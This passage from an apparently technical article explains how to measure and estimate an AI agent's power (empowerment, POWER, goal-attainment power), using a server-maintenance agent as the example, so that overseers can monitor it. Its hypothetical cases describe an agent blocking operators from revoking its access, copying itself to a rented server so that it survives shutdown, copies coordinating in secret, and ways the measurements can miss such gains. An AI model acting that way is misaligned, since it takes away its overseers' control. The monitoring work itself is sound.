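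Some comparisons don't depend on the distribution. The administrator's configurations include the user's, so the administrator can do at least as well for every goal, and the user account can't rank higher under any distribution. The off state can rank highest only because neither account lets the agent switch itself off. If the administrator account had a shutdown command, the off state could never have more POWER than that account. When neither position's options include the other's, the ranking can depend on the distribution. Turner and colleagues handle those cases by considering every way of reassigning a distribution's rewards to different states and counting how many of the resulting versions favour each position. They use the same method to argue that most goals favour power-seeking.

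### Rewards along the way

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because POWER uses a discount rate instead of an arbitrarily chosen horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps alternating with whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges, while POWER does.

They also give a pair of environments that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one offers more control. For a similar example, suppose there are two servers, and an agent on each puts its server into one of two test set-ups before the server moves to one of two permanent set-ups. The test set-up determines the permanent one on the first server, while the agent chooses the two separately on the second. Empowerment is one bit after one step and one bit after two on both servers, because there are two possible results each time. But only the second agent can pick the best test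 set-up and the best permanent one independently. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, its POWER is 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the first agent.

Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on the whole path could handle such cases. It would give 1 bit for the server where the test set-up determines the permanent one, and 2 bits for the server where the two are chosen separately.

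### Agents that are not optimal

Optimal value assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues criticize their own definition of power for this, using a lottery as an example. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win.

Their example is an environment with an astronomical number of actions. Half of them lead to a room on the left and half to a room on the right. From the left room, half the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. From the right room, one action leads to outcome 3, one to outcome 4 and all the others to outcome 5. An agent that explores at random will soon find outcomes 1, 2 and 5 but will almost certainly never find 3 or 4.

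The adjusted measure replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, an agent at the start that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER is 3/4 once it knows three outcomes and 5/6 once it knows all five. The adjustment also changes which room has more POWER. For an optimal agent, the right room has three outcomes and a POWER of 3/4, against 2/3 on the left. For the agent that has explored at random, the right room has only one known outcome and a POWER of 1/2, so moving left is the power-seeking action.

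An overseer could use both versions. The optimal version is an upper limit on what any agent could do in the same position, so it is safer to use when nobody knows the agent's abilities. The adjusted version is closer to what the agent can do today, but it requires an accurate list of what the agent knows, and it rises as the agent learns even if its accounts stay the same.

### Goal-attainment power

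Heitzig and Potham (2025) use simpler goals in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Each goal is a set of states, such as "every configuration with up-to-date patches", which the agent either attains or doesn't. They designed the measure for people whose power an AI should protect, and they combine its values across many people, but the measure for one individual works for any agent.

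The calculation in their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, first gives the agent a capability C for each goal. C is 1 if the agent has already attained the goal and 0 if it is stuck somewhere else for good. Otherwise it is the expected C of the next state times a discount rate, given how the agent would behave if it had that goal. C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, with later attainment counted for less. The agent's power is

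I(s) = log2 of the sum over goals of C^z

where z is an exponent above 1, which they set to 2. Suppose the list of goals consists of "be switched off" and one goal for each of the 16 final configurations. Without discounting, the switched-off agent can attain one goal for certain, the user 4 and the administrator 16, so the readings are 0, 2 and 4 bits, the same as empowerment. With a discount rate of 0.9, both accounts lose 0.30 bits, because every configuration is a step away.

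Heitzig and Potham derive this form from seven axioms. Four of them say that:

- only the capabilities count, whichever goals they belong to;
- power rises smoothly with each capability;
- a goal that is equally attainable in two states has no effect on which state ranks higher;
- adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

These axioms imply that one calculates power by summing some function of C over the goals and then transforming the total. The other three axioms determine the function and the transformation. One requires power to rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the function must curve upwards. Another requires that discounting every capability equally never changes a ranking, which leaves only powers of C with an exponent above 1. The last requires an agent's power across two unconnected environments to be the sum of its power in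 each, so the transformation must be a logarithm.

The axioms for C allow a wider family of formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for pragmatic reasons. The axioms also leave the exponent z open, so its value needs a separate argument. An agent that can produce any of k outcomes at will has log2 k bits. If chance alone picks among the k outcomes, setting z to 2 gives −log2 k. They find this symmetry natural, since the agent has full control in the first case and nature has it in the second. An agent that can only roll a die has zero empowerment, but by this measure it has −2.58 bits, provided that the only goals are the six results.

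The exponent also makes the measure favour reliable actions. An agent that can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of empowerment. So does an agent that can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, because the outcome always identifies the choice. With z = 2, the measure gives the first agent 1 bit and the second log2 (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, because the second agent can attain each of its four outcomes at most half the time.

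C depends on how the agent actually behaves, so extra options can lower it. Suppose the maintenance agent makes mistakes, and is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to issue the command it needs as any particular wrong one. It attains its goal 71% of the time with the user account's 4 commands but only 33% of the time with the administrator's 16, and its goal-attainment power falls from 1.02 bits to 0.80 when it becomes an administrator. This is sensible when measuring the power of a person whom an AI is meant to help, since having too many options to use well doesn't help them. For an overseer, however, C leaves out the damage an agent may do by mistake. An error-prone administrator may do more damage than an error-prone user, even though it attains fewer of its goals.

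Here too, someone has to choose the goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measurement if it splits some goals into many more variants than others, or makes some much broader. Suppose one of the 16 administrator configurations deletes the operators' logins, and the list has only two goals, "the operators can log in" and "the operators cannot log in". The switched-off agent and the user can attain only the first, so they have 0 bits, while the administrator can attain both and has 1 bit. As one alternative, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a goal instead of using a separate list. The measurement then depends on how finely the description of the environment divides it into states.

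## Deciding whose power is measured, over what, and for how long

The maintenance agent's administrator account has so far had 4 bits of empowerment, between 0.80 and 4 bits of goal-attainment power, and a POWER of 0.94 under one set of goals and 0 under another. The differences came from the way the calculation was set up. Whoever takes a reading has to choose:

- the measure;
- the boundary of the agent, meaning which copies, accounts, tools and helpers belong to it;
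- how finely to describe states;
- which goals to count;
- how far ahead to look;
- what to assume about the behaviour of other people and agents;
- the baseline to compare the reading with.

If any of these changes between two readings, the result can look like a change in the agent's power.

### The measure

Empowerment needs no list of goals, so it can register influence that nobody thought to ask about. POWER and goal-attainment power need goals, and they leave out influence that serves none of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two approaches through a quantity they call goal revelation. They consider a person who has one of several equally likely goals, and ask how many bits an observer would learn about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

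floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. The middle one holds because a goal affects events only through the person's actions. The first holds because an observer could guess the person's goal by checking which goal was attained. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality uses the error rate to put an upper limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty. With two goals, each attained 90% of the time, the lower bound is 0.53 bits. With four goals, always attained, it is 2 bits, the most anyone could learn about a choice among four.

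The floor is calculated from goal-attainment power but is a different number. Goal-attainment power can exceed empowerment, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that it is never smaller than empowerment for a perfectly rational agent that chooses once, if every outcome is a goal and the exponent is 1. So 2 bits of goal-attainment power can't be compared directly with 2 bits of empowerment.

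High empowerment doesn't guarantee that any goal is attainable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example that amounts to a person in a hall with four doors and a board of seven switches. There are four possible goals, each to enter a different room. On each of three turns, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait, and an assistant decides whether the doors or the switches work. With working switches, the person has 8 distinguishable moves per turn, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of events, or 9 bits. With working doors, the person can enter one of four rooms on one of three turns, or stay in the hall, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would turn on the switches and make all four goals unattainable. Counting only final states gives the same ranking, with 64 states for the switches and 5 for the doors.

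Goal revelation has a different weakness. Suppose a person wants one of two things, and an interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise visibly fails. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone crosses the wires so that each button delivers the other thing, the person never gets what they want, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because events depend on the goal just as much. Empowerment is also 0.9 bits in both cases, while the floor drops from 0.53 bits to 0.

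These examples are strong objections to using empowerment to protect a person, but weaker objections to using it on an AI. An agent that notices the crossed wires can press the other button, so 0.9 bits fairly describes what it could do. An overseer who doesn't know an agent's goals also can't be sure that the switches are worthless to it.

To check how often the measures disagree in environments not designed to separate them, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, an agent chooses once among 8 actions, which lead to 5 outcomes with random probabilities, and the outcomes are the goals. The chain held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

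They then ranked the states in each environment by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 between goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. A tau of 0.58 means that two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same top state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did in 41.8%, compared with 2% expected by chance. When the top states differed, they were usually close in rank, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

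Any of these measures would probably separate a strong position from a weak one, but a close comparison can depend on which measure the overseer picks. Real systems may well show less agreement between measures than the simulation did, because the simulation had no influence outside the listed goals and no crossed wires, and agreement fell as the environments grew. Between empowerment and goal revelation, tau fell from 0.86 with 4 actions and 3 outcomes to 0.70 with 12 actions and 8 outcomes.

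POWER and empowerment can also disagree, as they did for the two servers whose test set-ups gave them equal empowerment but different POWER. In a version of the odd-and-even case from Turner and colleagues, the agent backs up the server to one of two disks every night, and the server returns to the same ready state every morning. From the ready state, there are two possible states after an odd number of steps and one after an even number, so empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits however far ahead one looks. With uniform rewards, POWER instead settles at 7/12 as the discount rate approaches 1.

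Turner conjectures a link between the two measures for environments where actions are reliable and at least one state is permanent. An agent that can choose among k states after t steps should have a POWER of at least

(1 − w) × (average of one draw) + w × (average of the highest of k draws), where w = (1 − g) × g^(t−1)

The weight w is small because the agent might hold its chosen state for only one step. With uniform rewards and 16 states one step away, the guarantee is 0.72 at a discount rate of 0.5 but 0.504 at 0.99, barely above the 0.5 of an agent with no choices. The administrator account has a power of 0.94 because its 16 configurations are permanent. Four bits of empowerment over something that soon resets may therefore be worth almost nothing over a long horizon.

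Goal-attainment power can even fall as an agent's options increase, as it did for the error-prone maintenance agent. *A Fair Objective* gives an approximate formula for the best number of options, which is between six and seven for that agent. Empowerment doesn't fall in this way because it assumes that the agent chooses without error.

### The boundary of the agent

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries between itself and its environment. Suppose the company runs two copies of the maintenance agent on one server, and the administrator account opens only if both request it. One copy can reach 4 configurations while the other makes no request, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. Counted as one agent, the two copies can reach 16 configurations and have 4 bits.

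If the boundary is drawn around one copy, an overseer can tell what each process gained, and measured power doesn't rise just because the company starts more copies. A boundary around all the copies is safer if they can communicate, or if they would make the same decision without communicating, which is plausible for copies of the same model.

Helpers are harder to assign to either the agent or the environment. Suppose a technician does whatever the agent asks by email, including anything an administrator could do. If he counts as part of the environment, the agent has 4 bits of power, but only on the assumption that he keeps complying. If he counts as part of the agent, the measurement also includes things he could do for his own reasons, such as unplugging the server. Treating him as part of the environment is better, because the overseer can then vary the assumption about how compliant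 he is.

An agent can also extend itself. If the maintenance agent starts a copy on a rented server and the operators then switch off the original, measuring the original process gives 0 bits even though the copy is still running. One remedy is to define the agent as the original process and every process it started, directly or indirectly, together with every account those processes can use. This requires good records, because the measurement will leave out any copy the records miss.

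### How finely to describe states

Suppose the user account also has 10 cosmetic on/off settings in its own profile, such as the colour of the menu bar, which the administrator account can't change. The user account now has 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 possible outcomes, or 12 bits of empowerment, while the administrator account has 4 bits. If rewards depend only on the original configurations, POWER stays at 0.80 for the user account and 0.94 for the administrator account.

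POWER has this advantage only if the goals leave out the cosmetic settings. If each of the 4,096 outcomes gets its own random reward, the user account's POWER is 4,096/4,097, more than the administrator's. The problem is worse if the state includes a permanent record of every command the agent sends, even commands that have no effect, and each possible record gets its own random reward. An agent that is switched off but can still send as many different commands as an administrator then has as much POWER, because both can produce the same number of different records.

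Merging states that differ only in trivial ways solves this problem, but it can also hide differences that matter. If the state description records only whether the website is up, and all 16 administrator configurations keep it up, then the administrator has 0 bits of empowerment, even though one of those configurations deletes the operators' logins.

A fine description is better when nobody knows which details matter, and a coarse one is better when the overseer can name them. It is often worth measuring power with both. If a rise appears only in the fine description, it may come from something like menu colours, and someone can check which states the extra bits came from. *A Fair Objective* warns that the choice of detail and goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and with them wishful thinking. The warning is about AI systems that act on their own models of human power,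 but it applies equally to a company measuring its own product.

### Which goals to count

Measuring power over random goals requires few assumptions about what the agent wants, so it suits an overseer who doesn't know. But a dangerous gain may barely change the average. Under uniform rewards, for example, the administrator account adds only 0.14. If the only goal is "the operators cannot log in", the account raises POWER from 0 to 1. A list of harmful goals gives a much clearer warning, but only for the harms on the list.

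*A Fair Objective* also describes an intermediate approach that weights goals by likelihood and updates the weights as evidence comes in. It suggests this for people an AI is meant to help. For an AI that may be hiding its goals, updating would bring back the problem that goal-free measurement was supposed to avoid.

The list of goals also determines the lowest possible reading. *A Fair Objective* requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so an agent has always attained something and its goal-attainment power can't fall below 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead require that no goal is already attained at the start, because their observer would otherwise have nothing to learn from the person's behaviour. Under that rule, if no goal is attainable, the reading is the logarithm of 0, or minus infinity. For the maintenance agent, a list of only the 16 final configurations gives minus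 infinity when the agent is off, and adding the goal "be switched off" changes that to 0. Any average that includes a reading of minus infinity is useless, so an overseer who plans to average readings needs the longer list.

Some goals concern the whole course of events and not just the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the examples "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" and "never enter the room". In security, an equivalent might be to copy the customer records to an outside address and leave the server exactly as it was. If states describe only the server's configuration, the theft adds nothing to any of the three measures. If the state also includes whether the records have left the company, the user account's outcomes double from 4 to 8 and its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. Recording the whole history would also cover the theft, but it would bring back the problem with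 logs, so it is better to record a few chosen events.

### How far ahead to look

Suppose the agent can log in to the administrator account and out again at any time, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. By Turner and colleagues' bound, logging in can then change POWER by at most 1 − g, where g is the discount rate. This limit is 0.5 at a discount rate of 0.5, 0.1 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. The user can do everything the administrator can, one step later, and a delay of one step matters little when the discount rate is close to 1. POWER measured at such a rate may therefore change very little when the agent acquires an account that was always within reach.

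The limit on gains holds even if the agent can't log out again. If the agent can reach a stronger position in one step that is certain to succeed, taking that step raises its POWER by at most 1 − g. When g is close to 1, POWER therefore rises when someone leaves a password in a file the agent can read, but hardly changes when the agent uses the password. Permanent losses have no such limit. Switching off the administrator lowers POWER from 0.94 to 0.50 at any discount rate.

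Turner proves that if every state can reach every other, POWER is the same in every state at the extreme discount rate of 1. On a server where no change is permanent, POWER at this discount rate would be the same for a user as for an administrator.

The ranking of states by POWER may still be informative when the differences are tiny. Turner argues that this ranking stops changing above some discount rate, because POWER varies smoothly with the discount rate. Smoothness isn't enough in general, since a smooth difference can change sign infinitely often. But the result does hold for any finite list of goals, because each goal's optimal value is then built from finitely many ratios of polynomials in the discount rate, and the difference between two such functions can change sign only finitely often.

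At lower discount rates, the order can change. Compare an agent that already has the user account's 4 permanent configurations with one that has asked for administrator access and must wait ten steps before choosing among 16. Turner gives a formula for delays like this, in which the POWER of the waiting agent is

(1 − g¹⁰) × 0.5 + g¹⁰ × 0.94

At a discount rate of 0.9 this is 0.65, less than the user's 0.80. At 0.99 it is 0.90. The two agents' values are equal at a discount rate of about 0.96.

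A long time horizon suits decisions about an agent's permissions before it goes into use, because it includes power the agent could gain gradually. A short horizon is better for detecting when the agent takes something. An overseer who has the resources should compute both, since neither replaces the other.

### What other people and agents do

An agent's measured power depends on how the people around it would respond. Suppose an operator who catches the administrator's command permanently restores the server to a fixed safe configuration that isn't one of the 16. The agent can't tell in advance whether the operator is watching.

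| Assumption about the operator | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 4 | 0.94 |
| Intervenes half the time | 2 | 0.72 |
| Always intervenes | 0 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the administrator has as much empowerment as an unwatched user but less POWER (0.72 against 0.80). The last row is the risky one for an overseer to rely on, because the agent's score is zero only if the safeguard works. Assuming that nobody intervenes is the safer default because it gives an upper limit on the agent's power. The gap between the first row and the others shows how much the company relies on the operator.

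*A Fair Objective* averages the behaviour of other people over all the goals they might have. Its model lets people react to what the AI has already done, but doesn't assume they choose the best response to the AI's whole policy, which they can't observe. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also fix the other party's behaviour before calculating anything. In their example with doors and switches, the same person in the same hall has 9 bits or 3.70 bits of power, depending only on what the assistant does.

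Averaging over what other agents might do can hide control that an agent would have if it could predict them. Suppose two copies of the agent each choose one of two settings, and a service runs only if the settings match. If the second copy chooses by a fair coin toss that the first can't see, the first has no influence over whether the service runs and scores 0 bits. If the second always picks the same setting, the first has full control and scores 1 bit. Copies that coordinate in secret would also have full control, so an overseer who assumes that the other copy acts at random will underestimate their power.

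Harris extended POWER to environments with more than one agent, and studies a human alongside an AI that has the upper hand. He regards this as a useful model of the limit case but not of the period before it. A company whose operators can still switch the agent off is in that earlier period, so it needs a model of what those operators would do.

### The baseline

A reading of 4 bits means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is an earlier reading. Another is an estimate of what the reading would be now if the agent had done nothing. If the operators give the agent administrator access at noon, as they had planned, the new reading is higher than the earlier one but no higher than the estimate. If they plan to take its administrator access away at noon and the agent blocks them, the new reading is higher than the estimate but no higher than the earlier one.

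| | Change since the morning | Change compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Operators grant access as planned | +2 bits | 0 bits |
| Agent blocks the loss of access | 0 bits | +2 bits |

The earlier reading is easy to obtain, but using it as the baseline counts the operators' decision as the agent's gain and misses the agent's resistance. Comparing the agent with one that does nothing gets both cases right, but someone has to work out what would have happened if the agent had not acted. This comparison can also count ordinary work as a gain. If the server would crash without maintenance and leave the agent with no options, then every successful day of maintenance by an agent with a user account adds 2 bits. An overseer could instead compare the agent with a human technician who has the same account and does the same job, so that routine maintenance adds nothing.

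The definition of a power-seeking action also includes a baseline, because it compares the action with another the agent could have taken. At a discount rate of 0.9, opening the administrator account gives the agent 0.44 more POWER than settling on one permanent configuration, but at most 0.1 more than waiting one step and keeping the option to open it. Researchers who penalise changes in POWER during training must also choose a baseline, and their choice affects what the agent learns to do.

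## Estimating the measures from recorded behaviour

Every calculation so far began with a complete table of what each action does in each state. Nobody has such a table for a working server, but the company has logs. Each entry records a state, the command the agent issued there and the state that followed. Researchers estimate empowerment from records like these in three ways. They learn the table from the records and compute empowerment as before, train a neural network to predict the action from its result, or train one to match actions with results.

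### Learning a model of the environment

The simplest model estimates transition probabilities by counting. To check their estimator, Song and colleagues counted how often an action led from one state to another and divided by how often agents had taken that action in the starting state.

When a log contains only a few tries of each command, chance differences in the outcomes look like control. Suppose an agent has 16 commands, and the server moves at random to one of 16 states whichever command the agent issues. Empowerment is zero, but the estimate averages more than one bit with ten tries of each command, and about 0.01 bits with a thousand.

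Counting fails for quantities such as angles and speeds, because the same value almost never occurs twice. Jung and colleagues instead fitted a Gaussian process for each action and each state variable. This method predicts a quantity from similar past cases and estimates the uncertainty of the prediction, which they used as the noise in the empowerment formula. To look several steps ahead, they fed each predicted state back into the model as if it were certain. This understates the noise, so outcomes look easier to tell apart than they are and the empowerment estimate is too high. They considered the error negligible over the three to five steps they used, but it would grow over a longer horizon.

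In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) reduced the computation needed to estimate empowerment for continuous actions by replacing random sampling with formulas that carry a mean and a variance through a neural network. On a simulated pendulum, their estimate was highest when the pendulum stood upright, as it should be. But they built the pendulum's known physics into the network and left learning it from data to later work.

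### Guessing the action from its result

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided a model of the environment because accurate ones are hard to learn. Since mutual information is symmetric, it also equals H(A) − H(A | S′), the uncertainty about the action before we see the result minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing the second term requires the true probability of each action given its result, which nobody knows. David Barber and Felix Agakov showed in 2003 that one can use a guess instead:

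I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log2 q(a | s, s′)

Here q is any rule that assigns a probability to each action given the states before and after it. In practice, q is a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions.

This is a lower bound because the formula subtracts the average of −log2 q, a penalty that is large when the network gave the true action a low probability. That average is smallest when the network gives the true probabilities, and it then equals the remaining uncertainty H(A | S′). Otherwise the formula subtracts too much. For example, if the user account's 4 commands are equally likely, H(A) is 2 bits. A network that always gives the right command a probability of 0.7 yields an estimate of 1.49 bits, and an untrained network that gives every command 0.25 yields 0.

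To get from mutual information to empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende also adjust how the agent chooses its actions. They train the network on what the agent has done, shift the agent towards the action sequences that the network identifies reliably, collect new data and repeat. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the relationship as a chain:

estimate ≤ information under the policy in use ≤ empowerment

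The estimate equals the middle quantity when the network's guesses match the true probabilities, and the middle quantity equals empowerment when the policy is already the best one. The same work explains why guessing actions is usually easier than predicting states. In its grid world, four different cells can follow the central one, but only one action leads to each of them. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) lists three distributions that must still be learned to steer an agent this way: the guesser, the source of the trial actions and the policy that controls the agent.

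Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in environments of up to 400 states, giving their networks only 20-by-20 images. In an environment with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. If R² were the squared correlation, it would also be 1.00, so the estimates presumably ranked positions almost perfectly but were somewhat off in absolute size. Such estimates are good enough for comparing positions, but less suitable for an alarm set at a fixed number of bits. In another test, where a locked door separated two rooms, estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door.

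### Matching actions to results

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the third method, mainly as a way to learn useful summaries of data. Take K recorded pairs of action and result from the same state. Show a network one action and all K results, and train it to pick the result that belongs to the action. If P is the probability that the network gives to the right result, then

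I(A; S′) ≥ log2 K + average of log2 P

A network that guesses blindly gives each result a probability of 1/K, which makes the right-hand side zero. The other K − 1 results are unrelated to the action, so any improvement on blind guessing has to come from the true pair. The original derivation relied on an approximation, but Poole, Ozair and colleagues proved the bound without it in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

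Because P can't exceed 1, the estimate can't exceed log2 K. With 256 samples, it can't exceed 8 bits, however much control the agent has. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, showed that it also falls short below this cap. If the true value is I bits, and every action is equally informative, the highest possible estimate is

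I − log2 (1 + (2^I − 1)/K)

For the maintenance agent, with all commands equally likely, this gives:

| Access | True value (bits) | Highest estimate, K = 16 | K = 256 | K = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | 2 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Administrator, one server | 4 | 3.05 | 3.92 | 3.99 |
| Administrator, two servers | 8 | 3.92 | 7.00 | 7.91 |
| Administrator, three servers | 12 | 3.99 | 7.91 | 11.00 |

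With 16 samples, becoming administrator of a second server raises the estimate by at most 0.87 bits, when the true increase is 4 bits. The method therefore understates the largest gains most, which is bad for an alarm. If the estimate stays flat near log2 K, the overseer should repeat the measurement with more samples.

Ryu and colleagues reduced the shortfall by adding the option "none of these results belongs to the action". This lets the network learn how much more likely each pair is than chance, not only which pair is most likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives a much more accurate estimate, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Poole and colleagues studied other bounds that have no cap at log2 K, and found that their estimates vary widely from sample to sample when the mutual information is large. They also constructed a blend of capped and uncapped bounds,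 with a setting that trades the shortfall against the variation.

### How much data a guarantee requires

Better methods can't remove the limit entirely. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) studied procedures that take N independent samples and return a number that is, with 99% confidence in any environment, no higher than the true mutual information. They proved that, with at least 96% probability, this number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log2 N + 7.2 bits. That is about 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 for a million.

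The proof relies on the fact that a sample isn't enough to tell a huge number of possible outcomes from a merely large one. Suppose a log contains N results, all different. There might be more possible results than atoms in the universe, or only some constant multiple of N², because N random draws from that many possibilities will rarely include a repeat. A procedure that has to be right in both cases can guarantee no more than the smaller number, whose logarithm is 2 log N plus a constant.

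This limit hardly matters for a single command, since the administrator account has only 4 bits of empowerment, but it matters for long sequences. If the agent issues ten commands, each from 16 alternatives, and every sequence leads to a different outcome, its empowerment is 40 bits, and no such guarantee can reach that value with fewer than about 86,000 samples. With a hundred commands, its empowerment is 400 bits, and reaching that value takes at least about 10^59 samples.

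The limit applies only to guarantees that hold in every environment, so an overseer who can assume something about the server, such as its number of distinct configurations, may do better. McAllester and Stratos also suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating the two entropies in H(S′) − H(S′ | A) separately, each from the prediction error of a trained model. Each error is at least as large as the entropy it estimates, so the difference between the errors can be too high or too low. In their experiments, though, it tracked large values better than the lower bounds did.

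*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tests a reward of similar form on agents in small grid worlds. The reward is the error of a network that predicts the next observation from the current one, minus the error of a network that also receives the action. Agents with this reward learned to reach the goal faster than agents without it in two of three environments. The result supports using the reward to encourage exploration, but Massari and colleagues needed three assumptions to connect it to empowerment, and they didn't compare it with exact empowerment values.

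### Attainable utility from sampled goals

POWER is an average over goals, so one can estimate it by drawing reward functions at random, finding the optimal value for each and averaging. Harris's POWERplay, an open-source toolkit released in 2022, does this for grid environments. The user specifies the grid, the discount rate and the distribution of rewards, and the program maps the POWER of every cell. It also handles a human and an AI in the same grid, with a setting for how closely their goals agree. POWERplay needs a complete description of the environment, so it can't be applied directly to logs.

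Sampling goals introduces an error of its own. Under uniform rewards, the reward of the best of 4 outcomes varies from goal to goal with a standard deviation of 0.16, and that of the best of 16 with one of 0.06. With 30 random goals for each account, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.163² + 0.055²) / 30) ≈ 0.03

The true difference between the user account (0.80) and the administrator account (0.94) is 0.14, about 4.5 standard errors, so 30 goals are enough to tell them apart.

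Smaller differences are easier to detect when the overseer uses the same goals before and after a step. For example, opening the administrator account with a command from the user account raised POWER by only 0.003 at a discount rate of 0.99. If the overseer draws 30 goals before the step and 30 different ones after it, the standard error is 0.014, which is too large to detect the rise. With the same 30 goals both times, most of the variation cancels out and the standard error falls to about 0.0006, which is small enough to detect it. An overseer who tracks POWER over time should therefore fix one set of goals at the start.

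A sample can also miss a rare goal that matters. If one goal in a thousand requires deleting the operators' logins, a random sample of 30 goals has a 97% chance of missing all such goals. It would take about 3,000 goals to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It's easier to add by hand any harmful goals one can think of and report them separately from the average.

Without a model, the overseer has to learn the optimal value of each goal from the logs. Because a reward function depends only on states, the overseer can label the same log with the rewards that each new goal would have given. A learning algorithm can then update the values as in a known environment, using the best next action each time, but with logged transitions instead of a transition table. Unlike the bounds above, this method tends to overestimate, because picking the highest of several uncertain values favours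 those that are too high by chance. The problem is worst for actions that are rare in the log.

Learning from scratch for each of hundreds of goals takes a lot of computation. Successor features reduce it by reusing what is learned about a policy across goals. Peter Dayan introduced the underlying idea in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues developed this form of it in 2017. The method represents each state by a few features and each goal by a set of weights on those features. It learns the discounted total of each feature that a given policy will collect. The policy's value for any goal is then the sum of those totals, weighted by that goal's weights.

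For example, suppose the features are security and speed, each between 0 and 1, and the discount rate is 0.9. A policy that moves the server in one step to a configuration with full security and no speed, and leaves it there, collects discounted totals of 9 for security and 0 for speed. A policy that moves it to full speed and no security collects 0 and 9, and one that moves it to a compromise with 0.8 of each collects 7.2 and 7.2. For an operator who cares only about security, the best policy is worth 9. For an operator who weights the two features equally, at half each, the compromise is worth 7.2 and the other two policies 4.5 each. Evaluating the three policies for another operator's goal takes three more weighted sums and no further learning.

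The best stored policy gives a lower bound on attainable utility, since a better policy may exist that hasn't been stored. If the compromise were missing from the list, the operator who weighs both features equally would get 4.5 instead of 7.2. Goals that the features can't express are left out entirely. For example, if the only features are security and speed, no set of weights represents the goal "the operators cannot log in".

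### What the agent did and what it could do

Empowerment and attainable utility describe what an agent could do, while a log records what it did. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the actions and later states in a log, and it is zero for an agent that always does the same thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this includes any agent that pursues one fixed goal without randomness. An administrator agent that runs the same backup every night has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, while a user agent that gets four different jobs has 2 bits.

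The score depends on the range of tasks. If the operators give the administrator agent eight equally likely tasks with distinct outcomes, and it always succeeds, its effective empowerment is 3 bits. With sixteen such tasks the score rises to 4 bits, although the account hasn't changed. If a hundred tasks lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the score can't exceed 1 bit. Pointless randomness also raises the score. An agent that picks at random among four equally good formats for a log file gains 2 bits, provided the state description includes the format.

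*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) also gives an upper limit: the effective empowerment of an action can't exceed the action's entropy, because learning the result can't remove more uncertainty about the action than there was. The paper uses a language model to estimate this entropy for people who are writing, based on how predictable their next words are. For a maintenance agent, the overseer could compute the entropy of the commands in the log. But this limits only effective empowerment. The backup agent, whose commands never vary and so have zero entropy, may still control the whole server.

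If the operators know which task the agent had in each run, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a bound that needs only two statistics. One is P, the share of runs in which the agent completed its assigned task. The other is k, the average number of listed tasks that a run completes, intended or not. With N equally likely tasks, the information that the agent's behaviour reveals about its task is at least

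P log2 (P / (k/N)) + (1 − P) log2 ((1 − P) / (1 − k/N))

The bound compares the actual success rate with k/N, the rate at which a run would complete a randomly chosen task by accident. With N = 8 tasks, k = 1 and a 90% success rate, the bound is 2.25 bits, so the agent's empowerment over the whole run is at least that large. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intended the bound for monitoring the power that users keep, but it works equally well for an agent whose tasks are assigned by operators. It depends on accurate labels of what each run achieved.

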